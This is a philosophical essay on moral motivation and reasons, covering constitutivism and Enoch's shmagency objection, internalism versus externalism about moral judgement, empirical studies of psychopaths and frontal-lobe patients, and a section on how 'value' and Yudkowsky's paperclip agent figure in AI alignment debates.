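If this is right, reasons for acting depend on an inclination, as Humeans say, but every agent has that inclination, because a creature without it would never fully act. Velleman therefore doesn't have to say that people ought to care about something they may not care about. He also rejects the claim that every action aims at the good. If "good" just means whatever the agent is after, the claim is empty, and if it means more, the claim implies that nobody knowingly pursues something bad.

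The drawback is that Velleman requires very little of agents. Anders can fasten the chain while fully aware of what he is doing and why. Velleman doesn't argue in the paper that autonomy requires concern for others, and it is hard to see how such an argument would go.

### Would rational agents want the same things?

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith expects fully rational agents to agree in what they want, even if they share no aim at the start. On that view, Anders has a reason to unchain the dogs if all of us, after reasoning well enough, would want someone in his position to do it.

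Smith supported his view with the history of moral argument. People once disagreed deeply about slavery and the position of women, and he thought argument had helped bring many of them to agree. This is some evidence for convergence, but Humeans can explain much of it. Wars and laws also helped to end slavery. Campaigners corrected false beliefs about enslaved people and appealed to sympathy that many listeners already had, so the history doesn't show that reasoning gave anyone a new final value.

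Smith's view would have better support if people who knew the same facts but started out caring about different things reasoned separately and came to care about the same things for their own sake. Mathematicians who have never met sometimes prove the same theorem, and Smith needs similar agreement in desires. We would have to identify the good reasoners without looking at what they ended up wanting, since otherwise we could guarantee agreement by dismissing everyone who disagreed. Even clear agreement among human beings, who share an evolutionary history, wouldn't show that Gibbard's coherent Caligula would come to agree with them.

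Rational agents might also converge on something other than morality. If each came to want its own life to go well, they would all have the same kind of desire, but they could still fight over land, and animals such as dogs would be no better off.

Smith has since replaced this argument with one based on what makes someone a good example of an agent. The new argument brings him closer to Korsgaard and Velleman, but it also exposes him to an objection that David Enoch made to all such views in 2006.

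### Why be an agent?

Enoch supposes that a constitutivist has found an aim that every agent must have, and imagines someone who replies, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent." A shmagent is much like an agent and does things much like actions, but lacks the constitutive aim. The rules of chess give no reasons to a person who doesn't care about playing chess, and the shmagent thinks the same is true of the rules of agency. He seems to need a reason to be an agent first. If there is such a reason, it doesn't come from the nature of agency, so constitutivists haven't explained where all reasons come from.

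Ferrero replies that agency, unlike chess, includes every other enterprise, since people who play chess, get married or run for office are all exercising agency. Nobody can stop being an agent and then consider whether to be one, as a person can with playing chess, because considering what there is reason to do is itself an exercise of agency. So the shmagent undermines his own challenge by asking for a reason to be an agent.

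Ferrero accepts that people can stop being agents. They do so when they fall asleep or die, though a person deciding whether to commit suicide is still weighing reasons. There may also be creatures that are completely indifferent to reasons. Ferrero thinks that if one of them happened to produce the shmagent's speech, it would be no more of a challenge than a parrot taught to recite it.

Enoch also suggests that someone might be unable to leave the game of agency but play it half-heartedly and under protest. A man playing chess at gunpoint can make the right moves without caring about the game. Ferrero answers that this man is still acting intentionally when he pretends to play. Someone who pretended to be an agent would also be acting intentionally, and so would be an agent.

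Ferrero says that his reply disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting him. The reply doesn't derive any particular norms from agency, or guarantee that agents will find a reason to go on being agents.

In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch answers that norms built into agency may be just as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have. He uses the shmagent to raise a question that agents can ask about themselves, so his argument doesn't need a real opponent who could be caught contradicting himself. He compares this question with one about his own patriotism, which he considers unjustified and has tried to get rid of, though the flag and the national anthem still move him. Telling him that he can't help caring about them doesn't answer his question about whether he should.

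Enoch is right that being unable to escape a motive doesn't give it authority. Still, he can use his capacity to weigh reasons to criticise his patriotism, but if he set that capacity aside, he would have nothing left to criticise it with. This supports Ferrero's claim that nobody can ask from outside agency why they should be an agent. It doesn't show that those who ask from inside will find a reason to be one.

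Constitutivists may not need to find a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even without one. A father has reasons to feed his child whether or not he had any reason to become a father. But most people would say those reasons come from the child's needs, not from the definition of a father. Constitutivists still have to explain how the nature of agency could give agents reasons, as the child's needs do. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that philosophers have overestimated Enoch's objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the norm of agency gets its authority.

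### How much could the argument deliver?

Silverstein distinguishes Enoch's objection from the worry that the aim of action is too thin to determine what people should do. How serious this worry is depends on whether a constitutivist wants to establish consistency, prudence or concern for others.

Consistency is the easiest norm to defend. Cullity and Gaut argue that a person who wants an end is irrational if he neither gives it up nor becomes motivated to take what he reasonably believes to be an acceptable means to it. This holds whatever he feels about the means or the principle. Plausibly, a creature that always ignored this norm would have no ends, and so wouldn't be an agent. But the norm only requires Anders to fit his actions to his ends, and if he wants the dogs to stay in the yard, he can satisfy it by buying a stronger chain.

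A constitutivist needs more than this to establish prudence. In her lectures, Korsgaard argues that a free agent must act on some law, but she admits that this doesn't settle how much the law covers. An agent could treat each desire as a reason when it arises, or she could be guided by the interests of her whole life. She acts on the moral law only if she follows principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together.

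Agents may have to look beyond the present moment, because most projects take time. A person couldn't build a fence over a weekend if Saturday's decisions had no influence on what they did on Sunday. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people depend on planning both for their own projects and for acting together, so someone who rejected the norms of planning would have to give up a great deal. But Bratman thinks these norms bind people only if they have a reason to govern themselves. Planning also doesn't require caring about one's future welfare. The man Parfit imagines, who doesn't care about future agony, could still make plans and keep to them.

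The agent that values only paperclips could plan for centuries, but as described, it never asks whether to act on its desire for them. Korsgaard's argument starts from that question, so it doesn't apply to this agent. If the agent did ask, it might endorse the desire and think of itself as a maker of paperclips. To show that it should also care about people, Korsgaard would have to persuade it that reasons are shared.

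Constitutivists could instead define agency so that it includes concern for others, but this would weaken Ferrero's defence. He relies on a thin idea of agency, roughly the capacity to ask for reasons and act on them. Nobody can ask why they should be an agent without having that capacity. Anders used it when he compared the price of a fence with the vets' bills. If agency also requires concern for others, Anders isn't an agent, and he can ask why he should become one while he goes on running the farm and chaining up the dogs.

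## Can someone sincerely judge an act wrong and not care?

Suppose the neighbour stops trying to show that being an agent already commits Anders to morality, and instead asks whether he agrees that it's wrong to leave the dogs chained outside. Anders thinks it over and says yes. Then he goes indoors, no more inclined to unchain them than before. Externalists about moral judgement think Anders could sincerely judge this wrong and still be unmoved. Judgement internalists think that either he doesn't really believe it's wrong or something is interfering with his motivation. Which view is right affects whether the neighbour should go on arguing.

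### How much work does the condition do?

The simplest version of judgement internalism, as Eggers defines it in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson*, is the claim that anyone who judges an act morally wrong necessarily has at least some motivation not to do it. A thief who thinks stealing is wrong would be a counterexample only if he felt no reluctance at all to steal.

Severely depressed people seem at times to judge an act wrong and not care. This is one reason many internalists limit their claim to people who are practically rational, as Smith does, or psychologically normal, as Jamie Dreier does. The condition gives internalists a second way to explain Anders. They no longer have to conclude from his indifference that he hasn't made the judgement, because he may have made it but not be rational, or not be normal.

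How much this concedes depends on what the condition means. Suppose a hundred farmers say that chaining dogs through the winter is wrong, and ninety of them feel some reluctance to do it. Of the other ten, six are severely depressed, and four are in good health but, like Anders, don't care. The unconditional version implies that none of the ten really made the judgement. If we limit the claim to psychologically normal people, and "normal" means free of mental illness, the six depressed farmers are no longer a problem but the other four still are. If "normal" means having the motives that most people have, the four are no longer a problem either. But then internalism is little more than the claim that people usually care about what they judge wrong, which externalists accept.

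The philosopher Adina Roskies raised a similar problem for Smith's condition in 2003. If being practically rational includes wanting to do what one judges best, then it is true by definition that rational people want to do what they judge right. This is not special to moral judgement, since it is just as true of judgements about which route to take to work. To avoid this problem, Smith has to explain what makes someone rational without mentioning the link between judgement and motivation, and then show that the link follows.

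Other internalists have weakened the claim differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has worked for twenty years to help the sick and poor because she thinks she morally ought to. She decides she has done enough and no longer feels any motivation to continue, although she still thinks she ought to. She isn't depressed, and it is hard to believe she has forgotten what "ought" means. "Deferred" internalists say that her present judgement counts as a moral one because it is suitably connected to her earlier judgements, which did motivate her. Jon Tresan has considered a communal version, in which the connection can be to other people's judgements. Anders's belief that the chain is wrong could then be a genuine moral belief because similar beliefs motivate his neighbours, though this would be impossible if everyone in the valley were like him.

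### Three claims that seem to conflict

Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates three claims around which he had organised his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. Moral judgements express beliefs about an objective matter of fact.
2. Someone who judges it right to do something is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
3. Motivation requires a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, and beliefs and desires are distinct states.

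Each claim is plausible alone, but the three are hard to combine. If the first claim is true, Anders's judgement is a belief. By the third claim, he could then have it without any matching desire, and so without being motivated. The second claim seems to rule this out.

A. J. Ayer and other non-cognitivists reject the first claim. Their successors, the expressivists, hold that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, or plans, as in Gibbard's account of what Caligula ought to do. If judging the chain wrong is disapproving of it, the judgement motivates because disapproval does. On this view, a moral argument works by changing the hearer's attitudes. Anders could accept all the neighbour's facts about cold and pain without accepting the conclusion, because accepting the conclusion means coming to disapprove.

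This makes it harder to explain how a moral argument could be reasoning. Suppose the neighbour says that if it is wrong to chain the dogs, it is wrong to pay a farmhand to do it. Someone could agree with this while having nothing against chaining dogs, so "wrong" in the first half of the sentence doesn't express disapproval. But if the word means something different there, the neighbour can't combine this sentence with "it is wrong to chain the dogs" to conclude that paying the farmhand is wrong. Peter Geach raised this problem in the 1960s. Many expressivists reply that accepting the "if" sentence commits a person to a pattern of attitudes, so that someone who accepted it and disapproved of chaining the dogs, but was happy to pay for it, would have conflicting attitudes. Philosophers still dispute whether this kind of conflict is a contradiction. Even if it is, the neighbour's argument can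 only extend a disapproval that Anders already has.

Externalists, including Foot in 1972 by Smith's account, reject the second claim. They think a moral argument can give someone a true belief without changing anything else about them. Whether the belief motivates them depends on their desires, such as a desire to be moral, sympathy, or a wish to be able to justify themselves to others. David Brink, a leading externalist, points out that if sympathy is a deep and common feature of human beings, moral beliefs will motivate most people quite predictably, even though they need not motivate everyone.

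McDowell and other anti-Humeans reject the third claim, so they think the belief an argument produces may be enough to motivate its hearer. Shafer-Landau rejects the second claim as well. He thinks moral beliefs can motivate people without help from a desire, but that exhaustion, depression or a powerful contrary impulse can prevent this.

Smith keeps all three. On his analysis, to believe that an act is right is to believe that we would all want it done if we were fully rational. Someone who believes this but does not want it done is incoherent, much like someone who believes the premises of an obviously valid argument but not its conclusion. Belief and desire remain distinct, but rationality requires them to match. On this view, a moral argument puts rational pressure on its hearer's desires, though Anders could also relieve that pressure by giving up the belief.

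In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* (2020), 69 per cent of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs, and 21 per cent favoured non-cognitivism. So most of them can't resolve the conflict as Ayer did, by denying that moral judgements are beliefs.

### Patrick, who agrees and doesn't care

Internalists often point to what happens when people change their minds. Suppose Jones, who believes that abortion is wrong, regularly joins a protest outside a clinic. Thomson then persuades her by argument that it is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop going, at least if she is a good and strong-willed person. The internalist's simple explanation is that her motivation came with her judgement and changed with it. Externalists have to say that she had some further desire, such as a desire to do whatever is right. Smith objects that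 wanting to do right as such would be a kind of fetish, though many externalists see nothing wrong with it.

An amoralist would be a direct counterexample to unconditional internalism. The best-developed example comes from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's 1999 paper *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation*. Virginia is risking her social position to help some politically persecuted strangers, and she tries to get Patrick to help too. Patrick agrees that helping would be right but says he doesn't care. He is honest and strong-willed, and he seems perfectly competent at moral thinking, but he never shows any interest in whether his behaviour fits his moral conclusions.

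R. M. Hare's reply to examples like this was that people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what others call right or wrong. An unrepentant criminal who wants a shorter sentence may tell the judge he knows what he did was "wrong", meaning only that the judge thinks it was. In the same way, Patrick may mean only that people like Virginia call helping right.

Some people do talk like this, but it is doubtful that every amoralist must. Brink argued that we can imagine someone who regards a demand as genuinely moral, not just conventional, and still doesn't care about it. Imagine that everyone in Anders's valley chains their dogs and sees nothing wrong with it. Anders works out for himself that the practice is wrong and persuades two friends to bring their dogs indoors, but he leaves his own chained outside. When he calls the practice wrong, he can't be reporting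 what people around him call wrong, because they call it fine. Hare could say that Anders is reporting what a better-informed public would call wrong. But it would be more natural to say that he has a moral opinion and doesn't act on it.

Svavarsdóttir treats Patrick's behaviour as something to explain, like the collapse of a bridge, rather than relying on finding this description more natural. He may be lying, he may have a faint motive that never shows, or he may believe that he ought to help and be indifferent. Internalists reject the last hypothesis as incoherent before looking at the evidence, so she thinks they owe a reason for excluding it. In her replies to critics, Svavarsdóttir (2001) says that internalists would have to show that internalism follows from the best account of moral concepts. It would then be circular to use internalism to decide which account is best, as they often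 do.

Skorupski (2001) accepts that Patrick is possible but questions his view of blame. If Patrick has a duty to help, he is to blame for not helping. But nobody deserves blame for doing what they had most reason to do, so Patrick should conclude that he has most reason to help. Patrick might accept this and ask what it has to do with him, and Skorupski doubts that anyone could answer. Or Patrick might say that people deserve blame even for doing what they had most reason to do. Skorupski thinks this would be cynical, because it treats blame as a device for controlling people, and he finds it unclear whether someone who thinks this way really understands what blame is.

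Wallace (2001) also distinguishes two ways Patrick could be unmoved. He might think the strangers' plight is a good reason to help and still not be moved by it, in which case he is irrational. Or he might agree that he has a moral obligation but deny that moral obligations give him any reason to act, much as Foot's rebel admits that a rule of etiquette applies to him but sees no reason to follow it. Wallace thinks this second Patrick is mistaken about his reasons but isn't irrational or confused about what "obligation" means. In either case, further argument about whether helping is right would be pointless, but if Patrick denies that morality gives him reasons, one can still argue with him about that.

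### Is the dispute about words or about minds?

Suppose internalists and externalists agree on every psychological fact about a man named Anders. He can tell cruel acts from kind ones, can follow and construct moral arguments, and would change his conclusions if someone showed him a mistake, but he doesn't have even a faint desire to act on them. Externalists say he judges cruel acts wrong, while strict internalists say he does something very similar to judging them wrong. Neither side expects him to behave differently if the other is right, so they seem to be disagreeing about the word "judge".

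The philosopher Jesse Prinz cites a study that offers some evidence about how people use the word "wrong". Participants read about a person who smokes marijuana and says it is wrong, but feels no guilt and has nothing against others who smoke it. Most concluded that this person didn't really think it was wrong. They thought that a second smoker, who said it wasn't wrong but felt guilty and disapproved of other smokers, really did think it was. These answers fit Hare's view quite well. But they may only show that people infer sincerity from feelings, because someone who calls his own act wrong and feels nothing about it is usually just saying what others expect.

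Professional philosophers disagree too. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers 2020) covers 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Dung reports that 41 per cent of the metaethicists favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism. Among everyone who answered the question, the survey's page on moral motivation lists 41 per cent for internalism and 39 per cent for externalism, with another 12 per cent undecided and 6 per cent who found the question too unclear to answer. When people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue well enough are also counted, support for internalism fell from 35 per cent in 2009 to 30 per cent in 2020, while support for externalism rose from 30 to 33 per cent. If it were obvious to anyone who understood the word "wrong" that moral judgements motivate, specialists would presumably not split so evenly. The split doesn't refute internalism, though,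 because conceptual truths can be hard to see.

In 1994 Smith thought that philosophers who analysed moral concepts differently than he did must be wrong about their own concepts. He now allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined. If so, some people may use "wrong" in a way that requires caring and others in a way that doesn't, and there would be no single answer to whether Anders judges the chain wrong.

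Still, part of the dispute is about psychology. Prinz defends internalism by arguing that moral judgements consist of emotions, and that emotions motivate. He cites brain-imaging studies in which people entered emotional states when making moral judgements, and experiments in which inducing disgust made people judge wrongdoing more harshly. If he is right, someone who lost the relevant emotions would lose the ability to make moral judgements, and not just the inclination to act on them. But the evidence would look much the same if emotions only accompanied moral judgements, which wouldn't be surprising, given how much morality matters to people. Studying people who lack those emotions would be more informative.

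### Psychopathic offenders

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, a lack of guilt and persistent antisocial behaviour. Several studies have tested psychopathic offenders with a task that psychologists developed for children. The experimenter describes forbidden acts and asks whether each would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting or pulling hair would not. Psychologists call talking in class a conventional transgression and hitting a moral one.

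In 1995 James Blair gave this task to ten psychopaths and ten other inmates of secure psychiatric hospitals in Britain. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* reports that the psychopaths struggled to distinguish moral from conventional transgressions. They tended to say that all the acts would be unacceptable no matter who allowed them, though one might have expected them to say that hitting people would be fine with permission. They were also less likely than the other inmates to mention the victim when explaining what was wrong with an act.

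Internalists have welcomed this result. If psychopaths can't tell a moral wrong from a breach of the rules, they may not have the concept of a moral wrong, in which case their indifference is no counterexample to internalism. But ten people is a very small sample, and Blair himself suggested that the men may have condemned everything to look reformed, which could have helped them get out of the secure hospital where they were held.

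Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a version of the task to avoid this problem, and gave it to 109 prisoners in a study published in 2012. They told the prisoners that half of the acts on a list had been rated beforehand as wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to identify those acts, so calling everything wrong would no longer make a good impression. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) note that this study found no relationship between a prisoner's total psychopathy score and his performance. Some components of psychopathy did predict performance, as did IQ.

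This result seems to support externalism, since it suggests that psychopathic offenders know what is wrong and do it anyway. But a prisoner can do well in the new format by working out how other people rated the acts, which is what Hare meant by using "wrong" in inverted commas. So although the new format removes the incentive to fake, it also makes it harder to tell whether the prisoners were giving their own opinions.

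Young and colleagues found a subtler difference. They gave 20 psychopathic and 25 non-psychopathic prisoners short stories in which someone did or didn't intend harm, and did or didn't cause it. The two groups gave similar answers about deliberate harm and failed attempts, but the psychopaths were more willing to call accidental harm permissible. An accident involves no bad intention, so someone who judges it harshly is probably responding to what happened to the victim. Young and colleagues suggest that the psychopaths were less affected by the victim's experience. If so, they may have known the rules about intentions without responding to the suffering those rules are partly meant to prevent.

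*Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study that bears more directly on Hare's reply because it separates people's own standards from their knowledge of society's. The participants were American online workers with different levels of psychopathic traits. Some said whether they personally found the acts in a set of moral dilemmas acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people with strong psychopathic traits differed only in how well they understood society's standards, the traits should have been related to both sets of answers in the same way. The results suggested that both their understanding and their personal standards were different. People with different personal standards may be acting consistently on their own moral opinions. They aren't amoralists in the philosophers' sense, because they don't judge the acts wrong.

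Other recent work suggests that "psychopathy" is too broad a category for this debate. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) found that the four groups of traits on the standard checklist relate to moral decisions in contrasting ways, which could explain why studies that use only a total score disagree. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without any feeling for the victim. It found that psychopathic traits did affect judgements when community volunteers were asked about frightening people separately from physically hurting them. So a person can give normal answers on one test of moral judgement and unusual ones on another.

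### Patients with frontal damage

Roskies thought patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, were better candidates. Many had led ordinary lives before the injury. Afterwards they scored normally on tests of intelligence and reasoning, and their moral claims matched other people's, but they had trouble behaving as they said people should. They also lacked the usual skin-conductance response, a slight increase in sweating, when they saw emotionally charged pictures. Roskies took this as evidence that they weren't motivated, and called them a "walking counterexample" to internalism.

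These patients are clearly better evidence than psychopaths in one respect. Someone injured at forty had already learned what "wrong" meant and had presumably used the word sincerely for decades. It would be strange if the injury had removed the concept but left him able to apply it correctly.

But the evidence that these patients lacked motivation is weak. Sweating is only an indirect sign of motivation, and people can be motivated to do something, such as pay their taxes, without sweating. In 1990, Antonio Damasio and colleagues found that such patients did not respond to disturbing pictures when they looked at them passively, but that their responses were much closer to normal when they had to comment on the pictures. Making a moral judgement is more like commenting on a picture than just looking at it. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine have argued that the patients are motivated when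 they make moral judgements.

The patients' behaviour is also ambiguous. They tend to manage their own affairs badly as well, so they may have a general difficulty with decisions that sometimes affects how they act in moral situations. People who suffer this damage as adults, unlike some who suffer it in early childhood, don't usually become violent. Their moral judgements may still restrain them, or they may just be keeping to old habits. Roskies acknowledged in 2007 that the evidence was inconclusive because nobody had yet done the best-designed tests.

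Better tests would help with these questions, but they couldn't settle the philosophical dispute on their own. Suppose researchers found a patient who passed every test of moral understanding, gave his own opinions rather than society's, and showed no motivation on any measure. He would be strong evidence against the view of psychological internalists such as Prinz. A conditional internalist could reply that someone with a brain injury isn't psychologically normal. An unconditional internalist could say that the patient's lack of motivation shows he no longer makes moral judgements. That reply would seem less and less reasonable as the evidence accumulated, but no measurement would contradict it, because the internalist treats motivation as part of what the word "judgement" means.

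### When has an argument convinced someone?

In his comments on Svavarsdóttir's paper, Johnson (2001) expects Virginia to keep describing the cruelty in more and more detail even after Patrick agrees that helping would be right. He asks why she would do this if she thought Patrick already accepted her conclusion and lacked any desire to be moral. He thinks she must believe that moral considerations have motivating power of their own. He quotes the expressivist C. L. Stevenson, who said that if you can't get a man to disapprove of something, "you will feel that you've failed to convince him" that it is wrong.

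Johnson is right that people often argue like this, but externalists can explain it. Someone with no interest in being moral may still feel pity, and a detailed description of a beating is a good way to arouse it. Virginia's change of approach is some evidence for externalism. She has stopped arguing that helping is right, perhaps because Patrick has already accepted that, and is now trying to get him to care about the victims. Svavarsdóttir suggests that morally committed people may go back over the considerations in the hope that someone like Patrick will connect with them emotionally. She also suspects that many of us give up on such people.

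If unconditional internalism is true, Stevenson's remark is literally correct, and Anders hasn't yet come to judge the chain wrong, whatever he told his neighbour. Once the neighbour convinces him, the motivation will follow. But internalism makes Anders harder to convince and no easier to motivate, because anything that prevents him from acquiring the motivation also prevents him from making the judgement. If Humeans are right that no reasoning can give him a concern for animals when nothing he already cares about leads to it, then no reasoning can bring him to judge that the chain is wrong either.

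An externalist would tell the neighbour that he has already won the argument and now needs to move Anders some other way, such as by arousing pity or mentioning the vets' bills again. A conditional internalist's advice would depend on why Anders feels nothing. If Anders hasn't really made the judgement, going over the argument again may help. If he has made it but is too depressed to care about anything, he needs treatment, and repeating the argument is unlikely to help.

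## What can words such as "good" and "value" do while their content is left open?

So far the neighbour has been trying to get Anders to care about one particular thing, the dogs' pain. But many people want to do what is right, or to live a good life, without being able to say exactly what that involves. If Anders wants this too, the neighbour may not need to give him a new concern, only to convince him that unchaining the dogs is part of what he already wants. "Right" and "good" would then be placeholders for whatever turns out to be worth pursuing.

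### A word that several theories can share

Some writers on AI alignment use "value" as a placeholder for whatever a very powerful AI should ultimately bring about. They disagree about what that is. Some would say happiness, knowledge, love and the other things people prize now, while others would say whatever people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. On either view, designers have to make the AI aim at the right target, keep that aim when it rewrites its own code, and find a way to correct mistakes. Calling the target "value" lets people work together on these problems before they have settled the ethics. The word stands for what the speaker thinks the outcome should contain, not for the goal that the designers give the AI. An AI that only carries out orders may have no goal resembling happiness, but its designers would still judge it by whether the results were good.

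People can leave the content of "value" open, though, and still assume a good deal about how that content affects an agent. If universalist moral internalism is true, a sufficiently capable machine will come to pursue the right goal whatever its designers have done, so they don't need to work out how to give it one. Someone who talks about the problem of giving a machine our values has therefore already rejected the universalist view, even without saying what those values are. It would be misleading to claim that "value" covers that view along with the others.

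### Does the paperclip agent disagree with us?

Yudkowsky uses a placeholder with even less content. He writes "it is better to go outside than to stay in" as "staying in <ᵥ going outside", and deliberately doesn't analyse the symbol <ᵥ, which also covers "preferable", "prudent" and similar words. He only needs the observation that some sentences involve this ranking and others, such as "it is sunny", don't, and that people can find out whether it is sunny without asking what is better. This observation is weaker than Hume's Law, because it allows that someone might still derive the ranking from plain facts.

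We can suppose that the agent that values only paperclips asks only factual questions, such as how many paperclips each plan would produce, and never ranks outcomes as better or worse or asks which ranking is justified. Yudkowsky thinks this is more illuminating than imagining that the agent has a rival ranking with paperclips at the top. If we imagine a rival ranking, we may wonder why such an intelligent agent hasn't noticed that ours is better justified, and start to worry that it isn't. If the agent asks only factual questions, it isn't disagreeing with us about the value of human life when it takes people apart for raw material, and we can't learn anything about that value by watching it.

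Much of this follows from how Yudkowsky describes the agent. If it chooses plans only by counting paperclips, no claim about goodness affects its choice. A universalist will deny that an agent could keep choosing this way once it fully understood what was good, and introducing a symbol doesn't answer that objection. Yudkowsky does show that if such an agent is possible, its indifference is no more evidence against morality than a thermostat's is.

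A very intelligent agent might compute our ranking, though it wouldn't use the result to choose its goals. Yudkowsky allows that such an agent might predict extremely accurately what people will say about right and wrong. To do that, it would probably have to work out something very like our ranking, just as an atheist can work out what a religion forbids.

### Wanting whatever is good

An agent that wants whatever is good, but isn't sure what that is, would be in a different position from one with a fixed utility for paperclips. Suppose the first agent assigns probability *p* to the hypothesis that only paperclips are good, and 1 − *p* to the hypothesis that harm to people counts too. Plan F makes more paperclips but harms people, so it scores 10 if only paperclips are good and 0 if harm counts. Plan G harms nobody and scores 8 either way. The expected score is 10*p* for F and 8 for G, so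 the agent prefers F if *p* is above 0.8 and G if it is below.

| Probability that only paperclips are good | Expected score of F | Expected score of G | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 8 | F |
| 0.8 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 0.7 | 7 | 8 | G |

An argument that lowers *p* from 0.9 to 0.7 will therefore change what the agent does, even if the argument is purely moral and gives the agent no new information about the consequences of either plan. Humeans can accept this. The agent has wanted whatever is good from the start and has only changed its mind about what that is, like someone who wants buried treasure and decides to dig in a different field.

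The calculation depends on scores under the two hypotheses being comparable. Suppose we multiply the scores under the paperclip hypothesis by ten, so that F scores 100 and G scores 80 if only paperclips are good. The plans' order and ratio under that hypothesis stay the same. But F's expected score is now 100*p*, and G's is 80*p* + 8 × (1 − *p*), so the agent prefers F whenever *p* is above about 0.29, and lowering *p* to 0.7 would not change its choice. Weighing moral theories this way requires saying how much a gain according to one theory is worth in terms of another, and philosophers haven't agreed how to do this.

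The agent also needs some idea of what it is looking for, or no argument could give it a reason to lower *p*. In the essay *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls a time when he thought he knew nothing about morality. He would now ask his younger self how he knew that morality didn't consist entirely of the rule "Do whatever Emperor Ming says". His younger self rejected that rule, so he did know something about what he was looking for. In Arbital, an online reference work about AI alignment, the article *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* says that however confused people are about goodness, they can rule out that paperclips are the only good thing. So an agent that seriously thought it 90 per cent likely that only paperclips are good might not mean by "good" what we do.

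An agent without a standing desire for whatever is good could follow the same argument, agree that *p* should be 0.7 or even 0.01, and still carry out plan F. The neighbour therefore has to hope that Anders has that desire.

### Does every rational agent want to do what it has reason to do?

The neighbour might say that Anders must have such a desire if he is rational, because a rational agent is by definition disposed to do what there is reason to do. Williams considered this defence of external reasons in *Internal and external reasons*. If Owen Wingrave had that disposition, he would be motivated to enlist as soon as he came to believe that his family's military tradition gave him a reason to, even though none of his earlier, more specific motives inclined him to join the army.

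Williams answers that this "merely puts off the problem". The proposal explains Owen's new motivation by a desire to do what there is reason to do and a belief that there is reason to enlist, but we still need to know the content of that belief. The only content Williams can find is that Owen would be motivated to enlist if he deliberated rationally. Williams was asking how that could be true of someone like Owen, and a desire that has no effect until Owen already believes it doesn't help explain this.

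This works well against anyone who accepts Williams's account of what a reason is, but Parfit and Scanlon don't accept it. They would say that Owen's belief is about what counts in favour of enlisting, not about what would motivate him, so the general disposition could move him once he had the belief. But the neighbour would still have to show that the dogs' pain counts in favour of unchaining them, and Anders's wish to do what he has reason to do doesn't establish that.

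Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, doubts that even knowing normative truths can settle what to do. Someone who knows that an act is good can still ask whether to do it. If we tell him that he ought to do what is good, he can still ask whether to do what he ought. Clarke-Doane thinks only non-cognitivists who treat "what ought I to do?" as the same question as "what to do?" avoid this problem, since answering the second question ends in an intention. But on their view, Anders won't conclude that he ought to unchain the dogs while he is still set on leaving them chained.

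### Is it a fetish to want to do what is right?

Suppose Lena visits a friend in hospital. She might go because she wants to do whatever is right and thinks that visiting is right. Philosophers call this de dicto moral motivation, and "whatever is right" is a placeholder in her desire. Or she might go because she wants to cheer her friend up, which is in fact the right thing to do. This is de re moral motivation. The desire contains no placeholder, and Lena needn't think about rightness at all.

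Smith argued that externalists about moral judgement have to explain good people's behaviour by a de dicto desire, meaning a desire to do whatever is right, and that this makes good people look bad. *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* (Bosco, 2025) sets out Smith's argument, which starts from cases like that of Jones, who stops protesting outside the clinic once Thomson has persuaded her that abortion is permissible. Externalists need a desire separate from the judgement to explain why a good person's motivation changes when her judgement does, and concern for a particular cause is not enough. In Bosco's example, someone who cares about the environment becomes motivated to give to a bee charity after learning that bees are in trouble. The same concern wouldn't explain why she changes her behaviour when someone convinces her that she has been unfair to a colleague. A desire to do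 whatever is right would explain every such change.

But then, Smith says, all of a good person's other moral concerns would derive from that desire. He thinks this is plainly false, because good people care directly about honesty, justice and how their friends and children are doing. He draws on Williams's example of a man who saves his wife partly because he thinks it is morally right. Williams said the man has "one thought too many". Smith concludes that externalists treat a moral fetish as the only moral virtue.

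Svavarsdóttir replies that externalists can allow a good person to have other basic concerns besides the desire to be moral. Lena can care about her friend and also about doing right. Someone who starts helping people because it is right may later come to care about them directly. People can also try to acquire such a concern on purpose, for what philosophers call proleptic reasons. Wallace accepts this reply but objects that, on Svavarsdóttir's account, the desire to be moral seems like a taste for clams, which some people happen to have and others don't. She doesn't explain why rightness deserves anyone's concern, so her account leaves open that morality could be a collective fetish. If Anders lacks the desire to be moral, nothing in her account implies that he is responding wrongly to what he knows.

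Other philosophers deny that anything is wrong with wanting to do right as such. Jonas Olson imagines someone who invites a self-absorbed friend to a party only because it would be wrong to make him very sad. In cases like this, the desire to do right serves as a safety device when warmer feelings fail. Bosco compares people who want to do right with Haley, who wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. Leafy vegetables with a lot of vitamin K are good for most people, but doctors advise against them for patients taking warfarin. Nobody thinks Haley ought to have a direct desire for vitamin K that switches off when she starts taking the drug. Zhang (2021) defends Smith and holds that people count as fetishists even if the desire to do right is only part of what moves them. But this seems harsh on Olson's host, who would otherwise have left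 the friend out.

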